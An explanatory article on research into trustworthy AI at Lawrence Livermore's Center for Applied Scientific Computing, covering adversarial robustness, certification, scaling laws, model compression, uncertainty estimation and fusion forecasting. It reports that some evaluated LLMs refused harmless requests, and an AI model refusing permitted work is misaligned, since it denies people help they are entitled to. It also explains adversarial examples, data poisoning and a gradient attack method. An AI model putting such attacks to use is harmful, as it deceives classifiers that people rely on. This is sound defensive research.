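# Lawrence Livermore's Center for Applied Scientific Computing and its research on trustworthy AI

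## What is the Center for Applied Scientific Computing, and why does it study trustworthy AI?

The Center for Applied Scientific Computing (CASC) is the research center for computing, applied mathematics and machine learning at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. LLNL reports to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the country's nuclear warheads and oversees the laboratories that design them. CASC supplies mathematics and software for that work, and LLNL also lists cyber security, energy security and intelligence analysis among the center's fields. Some of the center's staff study when people can rely on an AI model's output.

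### From twelve researchers to 160

Until 1996 the Laboratory housed the national supercomputer center for energy research. When that center and a computational science group moved to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Livermore needed a new home for its applied mathematicians and computer scientists. Steven Ashby and Michel McCoy founded CASC for that purpose in March 1996, according to LLNL's report on the center's tenth anniversary. They started with twelve researchers. Ashby wanted the group to work equally closely with the Laboratory's own programs and with universities, so that new ideas and new people kept coming in. Within five years CASC had almost 100 staff, partly because it helped meet the goals of ASCI, DOE's program for simulating nuclear weapons on supercomputers.

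Ashby ran the center until 2001 and Pete Eltgroth until 2006, when John Grosh took over. Lori Diachin was director from 2010 to 2016 and Jeffrey Hittinger from 2018 to 2025. Kathryn Mohror, who arrived as a postdoctoral researcher in 2010, has led it since 2025. By LLNL's count in 2026, CASC has 160 scientists in 12 groups.

The center's best-known products are mathematical libraries: HYPRE solves very large systems of linear equations, SUNDIALS handles nonlinear equations and steps them forward in time, and MFEM provides finite element methods, which break a physical object into small pieces for calculation. According to a companion LLNL article, the center's funders include NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program and the Advanced Scientific Computing Research program of DOE's Office of Science. Much of the research on trust is also funded by Laboratory Directed Research and Development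 (LDRD), the Laboratory's internal fund for exploratory work.

The center's background in numerical mathematics probably influenced its later work on trustworthy AI. People who write equation solvers expect to know roughly how large the error in an answer can be, and an ordinary neural network doesn't provide that bound.

### Why trust became a research subject

CASC's machine learning researchers call many of the Laboratory's applications "high regret", which LLNL defines as those where a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal. Weapons are the obvious example. The United States halted explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and weapons scientists have since relied heavily on simulations, old test data and smaller experiments. In fusion research, each laser shot at a fuel capsule is expensive, and researchers can test any one design only a few times. In biosecurity, CASC takes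 part in a military program that uses machine learning to find drugs against biological threats, where a bad prediction can lead a laboratory to pursue the wrong molecule.

With so few real tests, there are few chances to catch a model's mistakes by comparing its output with what actually happened. The difficulty goes deeper than that, though. Scientists most want a model's help with a design that nobody has tested, and that is exactly where its training data are thinnest. Refusing to use models has a price as well. In slides from 2023, Kailkhura, in *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, counted slow decisions alongside faulty ones as a source of danger and cost. (Bhavya Kailkhura is the CASC computer scientist who led the center's main early project on the subject.)

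The Laboratory 3D-prints metal parts and examines their insides with X-ray tomography. Suppose a neural network learns to sort these parts into sound and cracked from thousands of labelled scans, all from one printer and one scanner. It correctly classifies 99% of new scans from the same machines.

Then the workshop buys a new scanner that produces grainier images. Engineers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and they call the new scans out-of-distribution. The parts haven't changed, and a human inspector would adjust in minutes, but the network may start to pass cracked parts. The workshop couldn't tell this from the 99 percent figure, which applies only to the old scanner.

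Somebody who wants a cracked part to pass could alter the scan in a way that an inspector wouldn't notice but that makes the network output "sound". The altered scan is called an adversarial example. According to Kailkhura's slides, the same trick works on text and graphs, and its targets include spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors. Spammers and malware writers already rewrite their material to get past filters.

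Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs are altered or unfamiliar. It has an exact definition for deliberate attacks, in which an attacker may change an input x by at most ε. If the correct label is y, a classifier f is robust at x when f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size ε or less. Its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds. The new scanner does not fit this definition well, because it changes every pixel a little and some a lot, and nobody chose the changes to do harm. A model can be robust to deliberate attacks but not to unintended changes like these, or the reverse.

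Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a prediction may be wrong, and it assumes that some errors will get through. A useful inspection model would output "cracked, probability 60 percent" for a murky scan, and a person would then look at the part. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about nine in ten of the parts given a 90 percent probability of being cracked are cracked. A model that meets this condition is well calibrated, but many models are not. In a 2023 talk at UMBC, *Making Machine Learning Models Safer*, the Livermore researcher Kowshik Thopalli listed poor calibration among the common faults of leading models, along with sensitivity to corrupted inputs and weak performance on out-of-distribution data.

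A workshop might also adapt a foundation model instead of training its own network. A foundation model is a large model that a developer has trained on broad data and that others can fit to many tasks. The workshop then needs fewer labelled scans, but it depends on a system whose training data it did not choose and may never see. LLNL noted in 2026 that its scientific work increasingly relies on such models. They also make uncertainty harder to measure. Kathleen Schmidt, who leads CASC's group for uncertainty quantification and optimization, points out that rephrasing a prompt slightly can change the output of a large language model (LLM), a foundation model trained on text. An inspector who asks "Is this part cracked?" and then "Is this part sound?" may get contradictory answers.

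One could try to prove that the inspection software is correct, as CASC has done with software for another step in the same workshop. Matthew Sottile's LDRD project "Watching the Watchers" studied G-code, the low-level language that tells a 3D printer where to move. His team defined the exact meaning of each command in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and then proved that their printer simulator follows those definitions. LLNL reports in CASC's newsletter that the proofs took about six months and ran to some 15,000 lines. Engineers can use the simulator to check, for instance, that the nozzle never leaves its allowed space.

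The method needs a specification, and G-code has one. Researchers train neural networks to find cracks in scans because nobody has a complete written definition of what a crack looks like. So for neural networks, they can only prove something narrower.

### The project "Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning"

Kailkhura led LDRD project 20-ERD-014, which took on this problem. According to Kailkhura's *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, models behave in highly unpredictable ways when conditions in use differ from those in development, whether someone crafted the difference or it came from ordinary corruption such as noise. High-regret uses need predictable behavior, but the mathematics to guarantee that a deep neural network is correct and safe did not exist.

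One of the project's two aims was certification, which means proving something about a finished model's robustness. Testing the crack detector against attacks can reveal failures but can't prove there are none, because a cleverer attack might succeed. A certificate guarantees that no attack within the budget ε will succeed. A common method is to pass a whole range of inputs through the network, instead of a single scan, and compute upper and lower bounds on the values at each layer. If the lower bound on the score for "cracked" is higher than the upper bound on the score for "sound", no change within the budget can flip the answer. This method won't certify a model that isn't robust, but it can fail to certify one that is, because the bounds are usually loose.

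The second aim, assured design, was to train models to be provably robust to a wide range of distribution shifts. This is harder than the first aim because a certificate needs a precise description of the changes it covers, and the workshop can't give one for every scanner it might buy in the next ten years.

The project's output was mostly papers. Kailkhura lists sixteen publications from 2020 to 2022, and their subjects go well beyond the project's two aims. Some concern certification, including one on whether randomized smoothing, a popular certification method, withstands data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in a training set. Others deal with privacy, text generation, and adapting a network to new conditions after deployment. The project was also a joint effort with universities, much as Ashby had intended for CASC as a whole. Bo Li, a computer scientist at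 the University of Illinois, co-authored seven of the sixteen publications.

Kailkhura overstates the results in saying that the project opened the way to models that are "foolproof to intentional perturbations". A certificate covers only changes of a stated kind and up to a stated size, so it doesn't rule out attacks that use larger or different changes. The publication list is consistent with the more modest claim that the project produced new algorithms and theory for proving robustness. Kailkhura names automated threat recognition, asteroid detection and the security of critical infrastructure as areas that could benefit, but reports no deployment in any of them.

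### The researchers

Several people from that project still work on the subject. James Diffenderfer was first author of two of its papers, both about making networks smaller. Brian Bartoldson, who earned a PhD at Florida State University in 2020, co-wrote one of those papers and has since worked with Kailkhura on how well models withstand attacks. LLNL listed Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and Kailkhura among its authors at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026.

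Thopalli and Vivek Narayanaswamy, both CASC machine learning scientists in 2026, work more on whether a model can signal its own errors and on how it works internally. According to LLNL's profile of him, Narayanaswamy interned at the Laboratory for three summers while studying at Arizona State University, where he finished a PhD in January 2023, and is now in CASC's Machine Intelligence Group.

Peer-Timo Bremer's role is more managerial. He came to AI from data visualization and has held a joint appointment at CASC and the University of Utah. In March 2026, LLNL named him a Distinguished Member of Technical Staff, its highest technical rank (LLNL, 2026). He leads the LDRD fund's AI initiative and directs the AI Innovation Incubator, through which the Laboratory works with companies.

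Kailkhura began studying bad data before the current wave of AI. In his 2016 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, *Distributed Inference and Learning with Adversarial Data*, he studied how to reach reliable decisions when some of the data are corrupted or deliberately false, as when an enemy has taken over a few sensors in a network. He came to Livermore as an intern in 2015, returned as a postdoctoral researcher in 2016 and joined the staff in 2018. Adversarial examples resemble false sensor readings, since in both cases someone who knows the decision rule feeds it misleading inputs.

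He now leads the subject area "Safe and Responsible AI" at the Laboratory's Data Science Institute, and in LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery* he gives two views that go beyond his thesis. One is that AI failures "could behave in unfamiliar ways", and that people who leave the problem until later may be unprepared for the consequences. For example, a tired inspector misses hairline cracks, and a workshop can plan for that by checking small flaws twice. A crack-detecting network might miss a large, plain crack because of a speckle pattern in the corner of the scan, and nobody would think to double-check large, plain cracks.

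He also thinks the danger comes from ordinary users as well as adversaries. An adversary may poison the training data or attack the system directly, while a well-meaning user may trust the model without knowing where it tends to fail. Robust training does little for the well-meaning user, who needs some instruction and a model that indicates when its output is uncertain.

### The Data Science Institute

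Much of that instruction comes from the Institute, which is easy to confuse with CASC because many of the same people are involved in both. CASC is a research division whose scientists win funding for projects and publish the results. The Institute exists to connect data scientists across the Laboratory. Auten (2023) explains in *Celebrating the DSI's first five years* that three directorates (Computing, Engineering and Global Security) paid for its launch in 2018, and that it does not directly fund research. It runs seminars, reading groups and a consulting service that gives statistical help to other teams. It has also had some say in which projects get funded. The committees that review LDRD proposals had no data scientists on them until the Institute's council pushed for the change, even as more and more proposals relied on machine learning.

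The Institute's main training program is a 12-week summer internship for students. According to Auten, thousands of students apply each year for about 30 places. By 2023, more than 150 students had completed the internship and nearly 30 had received offers of permanent jobs. In the two-week Data Science Challenge, students from the University of California's Merced and Riverside campuses work in teams on a scientific problem. An immersion program gives the Laboratory's non-technical employees up to a year of on-the-job training with a mentor. It had two graduates in 2023. Andrew Gillette, a mathematician at CASC, leads a training program in AI and machine learning that is open to the whole Laboratory.

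## How well do models hold up under attack, on unfamiliar data and after compression?

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, and they still haven't solved one of the easiest standard tests. It uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a frog or a truck. Ordinary networks label nearly all of these photographs correctly when they aren't under attack, but in early 2024 the best defended network got only about 71% right under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated why the figure was so low and how far more computing power could raise it. All four authors worked at Livermore.

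### Training on attacked images

The usual defense is adversarial training, which means attacking the training images and teaching the network the correct labels anyway. Written as a formula, the goal is to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255.

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner part, the attacker finds the change δ that raises the loss most, while in the outer part the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

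Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. A pixel with red 120, green 200 and blue 40 could end up with red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208 and blue from 32 to 48. Most people wouldn't notice the change. But the attacker sets all 3,072 values in the image separately, and thousands of small shifts can add up to the outline of an ear or a beak.

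Nobody can search every possible change, so the researchers approximated the worst one. They started from a random change and computed the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each color value would increase the loss. Then they moved every value by 2/255 in that direction, pulled back any that had gone past the limit, and repeated this ten times for each image. A training step with this procedure takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

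Kailkhura has worked with Sijia Liu, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, on zeroth-order optimization, which doesn't require computing gradients. The method changes a model's weights or inputs slightly, compares the resulting losses and moves in the better direction, so it can train or attack a model using only the model's outputs.

### A formula for robustness

Because adversarial training costs so much, it helps to know in advance what a larger network or more data would buy. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights), on between 5 million and 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they produced the rest with seven image generators of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a score for how much a set of generated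 images differs from real ones. A perfect set scores 0, and their generators ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. After more than 200 training runs, they fitted this formula:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

L is the loss on test images, combining performance with and without an attack. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the training set grows, and E′ remains no matter how large both get.

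Poorer images raise E′, so the loss levels off at a higher value. They also lower B′, so adding more of them helps less. With the fitted constants, perfect images would give E′ = 0.48 and B′ = 9.9, while images from a generator with an FID of 6.79 give E′ = 0.67 and B′ = 5.6. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators that the team had left out of the fit.

Progress is slow because the fitted exponents are small (α = 0.24 and β = 0.23). Doubling the size of the network reduces the network-size term by only about 15%, and doubling the training set reduces the data term by about the same amount. Halving both terms takes a network 18 times as large and 20 times as many images, which requires roughly 370 times the computation.

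E′ also limits accuracy. In these experiments, accuracy under attack was close to 1.26 − 0.75L, where L is the loss. With perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing, the lowest predicted loss is 0.48, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. With images from the best generator in the study, the same calculation gives a limit of about 84%.

According to the formula, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network of 79 million parameters scored 71.59% with the same computing budget as a 267-million-parameter network that had scored 70.69%. The team's largest network, with 366 million parameters, classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The previous record under AutoAttack was 71.07%.

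Going much further this way isn't practical. The team estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best network used a little over 10^21 operations, several hundred million times fewer. Bartoldson and his co-authors concluded that the field needs better algorithms and network designs. He, Kailkhura and Davis Blalock had earlier surveyed ways to train networks with less computation in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2023).

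### What people see in the attacked images

A 90% ceiling could come from a flaw in the formula or in the test. To find out which, the team examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group labeled each attacked image and then its original, with no time limit, and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labeled the attacked images.

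On average, the three people labeled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. Some attacked images looked like a different object, such as a horse that looks like a dog. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labelers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, and the rest showed no clear object.

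The study's main claim is that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. This figure comes from the average person's error rate. Assuming people would have correctly labeled all 7,371 images that the network got right, the average person's accuracy is 90.46%. The direct count of invalid images is lower, at 727 in 10,000, or 7.3%.

About 7 points of the best network's 26% error rate, or a little over a quarter of its failures, come from images that no longer match their labels, and it makes little sense to count those against any classifier. The other 19 points are real errors on images that people could still recognize, and 16 points would remain even using the 10% figure. When the team removed the invalid images from the test, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

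The two 90% figures, one from the formula and one from people, agree less closely than they seem to. A more elaborate formula in the same study has a floor of 0.52, which implies 87%, and both formulas extrapolate far beyond any network trained so far. The human figure also isn't a ceiling in the same sense, because AutoAttack targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people would presumably lower their accuracy further. The study used only three labelers, all from one research group. They mislabeled more than one in ten of the original images, so the attack can't account for every invalid picture.

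The study also covers only tiny photographs and one kind of attack, and the share of invalid images depends on both. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a small test with an attack that lays geometric masks over larger photographs. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of some models dropped sharply even at the easy level. The people's accuracy suggests that invalid images don't explain those drops.

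### What followed

In April 2026 the Livermore network still ranked first on RobustBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 73.71%. Another group had added an operation to that network and reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cut this to 73.10%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% in 2025 with a different type of network, a result the leaderboard did not include. This result fits the Livermore argument that new designs are worth trying, since the constants fitted in the Livermore study apply only to one family of networks. The gain over the Livermore network is only about one point.

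Later work has made the remaining gap look harder to close. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class and measured how many independent directions those images vary in. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class varied in about 10 directions, while the set for an undefended network varied in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Such a set fills almost the whole space of images, so any picture of a dog lies very close to an image that the network labels "cat". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the best network's set varied in far more directions than real photographs do.

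A robust network that makes the same mistakes as people on some images may not classify images as people do in general. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people with networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, with one labeling a picture "lion", for example, and the other "race car". People mostly agreed with one another about these pictures, but each network matched them about half the time.

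The two networks' agreement with people must average 50%, because exactly one of them matches whichever label a person picks. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The networks still fall short of people, but by much less than the 50% average suggests.

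### Can a smaller network be more robust?

Compression makes a trained network smaller, either by removing weights (pruning) or by storing them with fewer bits (quantization). It matters for devices with little power, such as a battery-powered Mars rover that has to analyze noisy readings. In one early experiment, from 2019, pruning an image network cut its accuracy on corrupted photographs by as much as 40%, although its accuracy on clean ones held up.

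In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) suspected that the pruning methods were causing the trouble. As part of Kailkhura's LDRD project on safe machine learning, they pruned five image networks by six methods, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and trained five copies of each combination on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks under distribution shift, rather than attack, using CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and bad weather, to the CIFAR-10 test images.

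Two conventional methods, which remove weights during training or once at the end and then fine-tune, reduced robustness, as earlier studies had found. The other four come from research on "lottery tickets", small networks inside larger ones that can perform the task on their own. Two of these train the full network, remove weights, return to an early point in the training schedule and train again, repeating the cycle several times. They moderately improved both accuracy and robustness. The remaining two search a network of random, untrained weights for a subset that works. They gave the largest gains in robustness, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean images. In a separate test with wave-like patterns laid over the images, the networks found by this search lowered the error rate by up to 50 percentage points.

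The team then combined six pruned networks, half trained on images with added random noise and half on images with mixed distortions. A selector compared each batch of images with both kinds of training image and used only the networks trained on the more similar kind. This ensemble classified 92.75% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, up from the previous record of 92.17%, and used 54 megabytes, compared with 94 for the earlier network. On the harder CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the same approach raised the record from 65.14% to 71.3%. The altered training images and the combining of networks contributed a good deal to these records, so comparing each pruned network with its own full-size version gives better evidence that pruning itself can help. The team couldn't explain why only some methods worked, and the memory savings require specialized hardware.

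### Compressing language models

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) applied five compression methods to three leading LLMs of the time and scored the compressed models on eight dimensions of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and ethics. Three of the fifteen authors, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and Kailkhura, were at Livermore.

Quantization preserved trustworthiness better than pruning. A model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, a common format, and 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values per weight. According to *Decoding Compressed Trust*, a 4-bit model kept the trustworthiness of the original, but trustworthiness fell significantly at 3 bits, which allow 8 values. Pruning did significant damage even when it removed only half of the weights. Ordinary performance tests, which check how well a model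 answers questions, didn't reveal these losses. Moderate quantization sometimes improved scores for ethics and fairness, but LLNL notes that some models with better scores in those areas did worse on privacy.

The two studies used different pruning methods and tests, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. The image networks that became more robust were either fully retrained after each round of pruning or kept their random weights throughout. Hong and colleagues pruned finished LLMs, because retraining an LLM several times would cost far too much. When Diffenderfer's team used conventional pruning, their networks also lost robustness. The image tests check whether a network can correctly label a blurred photograph, for example, while a privacy test checks whether a model will reveal someone's phone number. There is no obvious reason why pruning should affect both in the same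 way.

Others have since found similar trade-offs with newer kinds of compression. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) covers low-rank factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of smaller ones, and identifies which layers matter most for trust. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Training them to reason more briefly usually harmed at least one aspect of trustworthiness, but which one depended on the model and the method. One version of Qwen3-8B trained this way stayed close to the original on all three aspects tested.

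Kailkhura also contributed to TrustLLM (2024), a Lehigh University-led evaluation of 16 LLMs, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. The team defined eight dimensions of trustworthiness and tested six of them on 30 public datasets, leaving out transparency and accountability because they are harder to measure. LLNL reports that none of the models was trustworthy in every respect, and that the best one at identifying stereotypes was right only 65% of the time. Some models also refused harmless requests, which inflated their safety scores. The scores are out of date because developers have since moved on to much stronger models, but the refusals are still a useful warning, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

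### Molecules outside the training range

A chemist looking for a new material usually wants a molecule with a property more extreme than any on record, so a model used in the search has to predict values outside its training data. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this situation. The team came from Livermore and Binghamton University, and the work is part of FLASK, an LDRD project led by Livermore's Brian Van Essen. For each of ten molecular properties, such as density and heat capacity, the team set aside the molecules with the rarest values, mostly the very high and very low ones, and trained models on the rest.

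None of the 15 models did well on all ten tasks. Even the best had an average error three times as high on unfamiliar molecules as on familiar ones. Most failed in the same way, with predictions that flattened out near the limits of the training data. If no training molecule had a density above 1.6, for example, such a model might predict about 1.6 for a molecule whose true density is 1.9. That prediction still marks the molecule as unusually dense, which is some help in ranking candidates, but it badly underestimates the density.

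Some models predicted density and heat capacity almost as well for unfamiliar molecules as for familiar ones, but none did well on four properties that depend on how a molecule's electrons are arranged. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect this is because the models' inputs contain no explicit information about electrons.

Chemists commonly pretrain foundation models on huge collections of molecules, hoping that what the models learn will carry over to new chemistry. In three such models, pretraining cut the error on familiar molecules by 12% to 35% but made no significant difference on unfamiliar ones. Pretraining a different model on computed values of another property worked better when the two properties were strongly correlated, but made predictions for unfamiliar molecules worse when they were only weakly related. That test was somewhat lenient, because the pretraining data included the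 molecules held out for testing. Still, a chemist with good data on a closely related property should probably try pretraining on it before paying for a larger collection of unlabeled molecules.

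## Can a model signal its own errors and show what it has learned?

A chemist who asks one of these models about a very dense molecule gets a single number, with no warning that it is less reliable than the model's other predictions. Livermore researchers have worked on adding such a warning by trying to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little training data. Random noise in an X-ray scan causes aleatoric uncertainty, which training on more scans would not reduce.

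The standard tool is an ensemble. Researchers train 10 to 20 networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions differ. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs, because they all learned from the same examples, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Training so many networks takes a lot of computation. *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2022) introduced Δ-UQ ("delta-UQ"), which gets a similar uncertainty estimate from one network. Three of the paper's four authors, including Peer-Timo Bremer, were at Livermore at the time.

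### One network, several reference points

Δ-UQ relies on anchoring, which replaces a network's usual input x with two inputs: a reference input r (the anchor) and the difference x − r. If x is 5, the network receives 3 and 2 when r is 3, and 4 and 1 when r is 4. Both pairs describe the same x, so the correct answer is the same for both.

In training, the software draws r at random from the training data at every step, and the network has to give the right answer whichever anchor comes up. A color image then takes up six channels instead of three, so the network's first layer gets bigger, but the rest of the design doesn't change. To make a prediction for a new x, the software pairs it with K different anchors, usually 10 to 20, and computes

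μ = (1/K) Σ f(r_k, x − r_k)

σ = √[ Σ (f(r_k, x − r_k) − μ)² / (K − 1) ]

Here f is the network, the mean μ is the prediction, and the standard deviation σ is the estimated uncertainty.

Suppose the workshop's network uses three anchors to estimate a crack's length in millimeters. It gives 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 for one part, and 1.0, 2.2 and 3.4 for another. The prediction is 2.2 millimeters for both, but σ is 0.2 for the first part and 1.2 for the second. If the workshop rejects parts with cracks longer than 3 millimeters, it can probably accept the first part, but someone should look at the second.

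It isn't obvious why changing the anchor should act like changing the network. Thiagarajan and colleagues started from an odd observation: if they subtracted the same constant from every input and trained again from the same starting weights, they got a slightly different network, even though the data held the same information. Their explanation uses the theory of very wide networks, in which a trained network's prediction depends on a measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel. For simple networks, that similarity depends on the product of the two inputs, and subtracting a constant c changes the product:

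(x₁ − c)·(x₂ − c) = x₁·x₂ − c·(x₁ + x₂ − c)

The numbers 1 and 2 have a product of 2, and 3 and 4 have a product of 12. Subtracting 1 from every number leaves the gaps between them unchanged but lowers the products to 0 and 6. The similarities have changed by different amounts, so the network fits the data differently.

Feeding a network r and x − r changes the products in almost the same way. Each anchor therefore acts like a slightly different network, but the answers vary less than in a real ensemble because training pushes the answers for different anchors toward each other. The argument is approximate and strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, so the evidence for Δ-UQ is mainly experimental.

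Thiagarajan and colleagues trained an anchored network on ImageNet that matched the ordinary version's 76.1% accuracy. They checked whether σ could separate clean photographs from heavily blurred ones. A randomly chosen blurred photograph had a higher σ than a randomly chosen clean one 97.5% of the time. The equivalent figure was 95.5% for an ensemble and 93.4% for an ordinary network's own confidence. Heavy blur is easy to detect, so these differences are little evidence of how the methods would compare on subtler shifts.

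A calibration test on 16 kinds of severe corruption is more informative. The researchers multiplied the network's class scores by 1 − σ, after rescaling σ to between 0 and 1. This lowers the network's confidence when the anchors disagree, without changing which class ranks first. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 19.4 for an ordinary network, 8.8 for an ensemble and 5.4 for the best competing method, which trains directly for calibration.

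The test closest to the Laboratory's own problems was a search for the highest point of an unknown function using as few evaluations as possible. The software starts with five or ten known points and uses predictions and uncertainties to choose each new one, much as a scientist might choose the next expensive experiment. Δ-UQ had the best average score on all 20 test problems, and its lead tended to grow with the number of variables. On one problem with eight variables, it scored 0.36, while the next-best method scored 0.11. However, the problems were all standard mathematical functions and did not involve noisy instruments or faulty parts.

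Δ-UQ avoids most of the computation needed to train an ensemble, but with ten anchors the network must still run ten times for each prediction. *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to networks that work on graphs, and one version can use a pretrained network.

### When the network ignores the anchor

An anchored network can learn to answer from the difference x − r alone, which is a bad shortcut because different pairs of x and r can have the same difference, as 5 − 3 and 9 − 7 do. *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) attributes this risk to the number of possible pairs. With 50,000 training images, there are more than a billion pairs, and training covers only a small fraction of them.

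The researchers suspected a problem because enlarging the pool of anchors from 5 to 50,000 barely raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images. Anchored networks beat ordinary ones by only 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Averaging over ten anchors, or searching for the best anchor for each image, took longer and gave about the same accuracy as using one.

The researchers' remedy is to hide the anchor in randomly chosen training steps. In those steps, the software replaces r with zeros, leaves x − r unchanged, and trains the network to give every class the same probability. This penalizes a network that picks a class from the difference alone. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-100 images, accuracy was 34.0% with ordinary training, 34.4% with the original anchoring and 38.1% with the remedy. When the researchers also used PixMix, a strong method for altering training images, the figures were 58.6%,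 58.4% and 59.6%, so most of the gain disappeared. Hiding the anchor too often also hurts performance when there are only a few dozen anchors to choose from.

A small spread doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. For example, a molecular model whose predictions flatten out could give the same wrong density with every anchor. *PAGER* (2023), another Livermore project, addresses this kind of failure in regression models, which predict numbers instead of classes. It sorts samples into risk levels by combining the uncertainty from anchoring with a second score for how badly a sample fits what the model has learned, so it can flag a prediction even when the spread is small.

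### Correcting simulations with a few experiments

Fusion scientists at Livermore need reliable uncertainty estimates because they get so few chances to check a prediction. At the Laboratory's National Ignition Facility (NIF), 192 laser beams heat a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel about the size of a BB pellet. NIF carries out only about ten full-scale experiments a year. Simulations supplement these experiments, but they leave out some physics. "We make approximations in these models," the physicist Brian Spears said in Science & Technology Review's *Cognitive Simulation* (2022).

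A surrogate model, a fast learned stand-in for a simulation, inherits the simulation's shortcomings. The Laboratory's scientists correct it by transfer learning. They train a network on many simulations, then adjust it with the few experimental results they have. They call this combination of simulation, experiment and machine learning cognitive simulation. In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021), the corrected model predicted all seven measured quantities much more accurately than the simulation did, but the validation set contained only seven shots.

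Adjusting thousands of weights to match so few experiments can fit a model to the noise in the measurements. *Transformer-Powered Surrogates Close the ICF Simulation-Experiment Gap with Extremely Limited Data* (2023) describes a surrogate that needs only a simple linear correction. The surrogate is built on the transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs. In tests that included real NIF experiments, its predictive error was about 40% lower than that of the best earlier neural network surrogates.

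### The ignition forecast

On December 5, 2022, a NIF capsule released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy after the laser had delivered 2.05. This was the first laboratory fusion experiment to reach ignition, defined here as releasing more energy than the laser delivers. A few days earlier, the cognitive simulation team had shown the Laboratory's leaders a forecast with a roughly even chance of ignition.

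Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues explain how they made the forecast in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2023). They trained a surrogate on about 30,000 capsule simulations, whose eight inputs describe flaws such as an uneven implosion or capsule material mixing into the fuel. Nobody can measure these flaws directly, so the team used Bayesian inference to find which combinations would reproduce the measurements from a record shot in August 2021 and several attempts to repeat it. This takes about a million model runs, far too many for the simulation itself.

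The repeats used the same design but gave different results, so the team used them to estimate how much the flaws vary from shot to shot. They then needed a surrogate for the new design, which had a slightly thicker capsule and more laser energy. With perhaps two weeks to make a prediction, they couldn't run another 30,000 simulations, so they ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and adapted the old surrogate by transfer learning. They ran the new surrogate over the estimated range of flaws and counted how often the energy released exceeded the laser energy. The forecast assumes that the new design would have about the same flaws as the old one.

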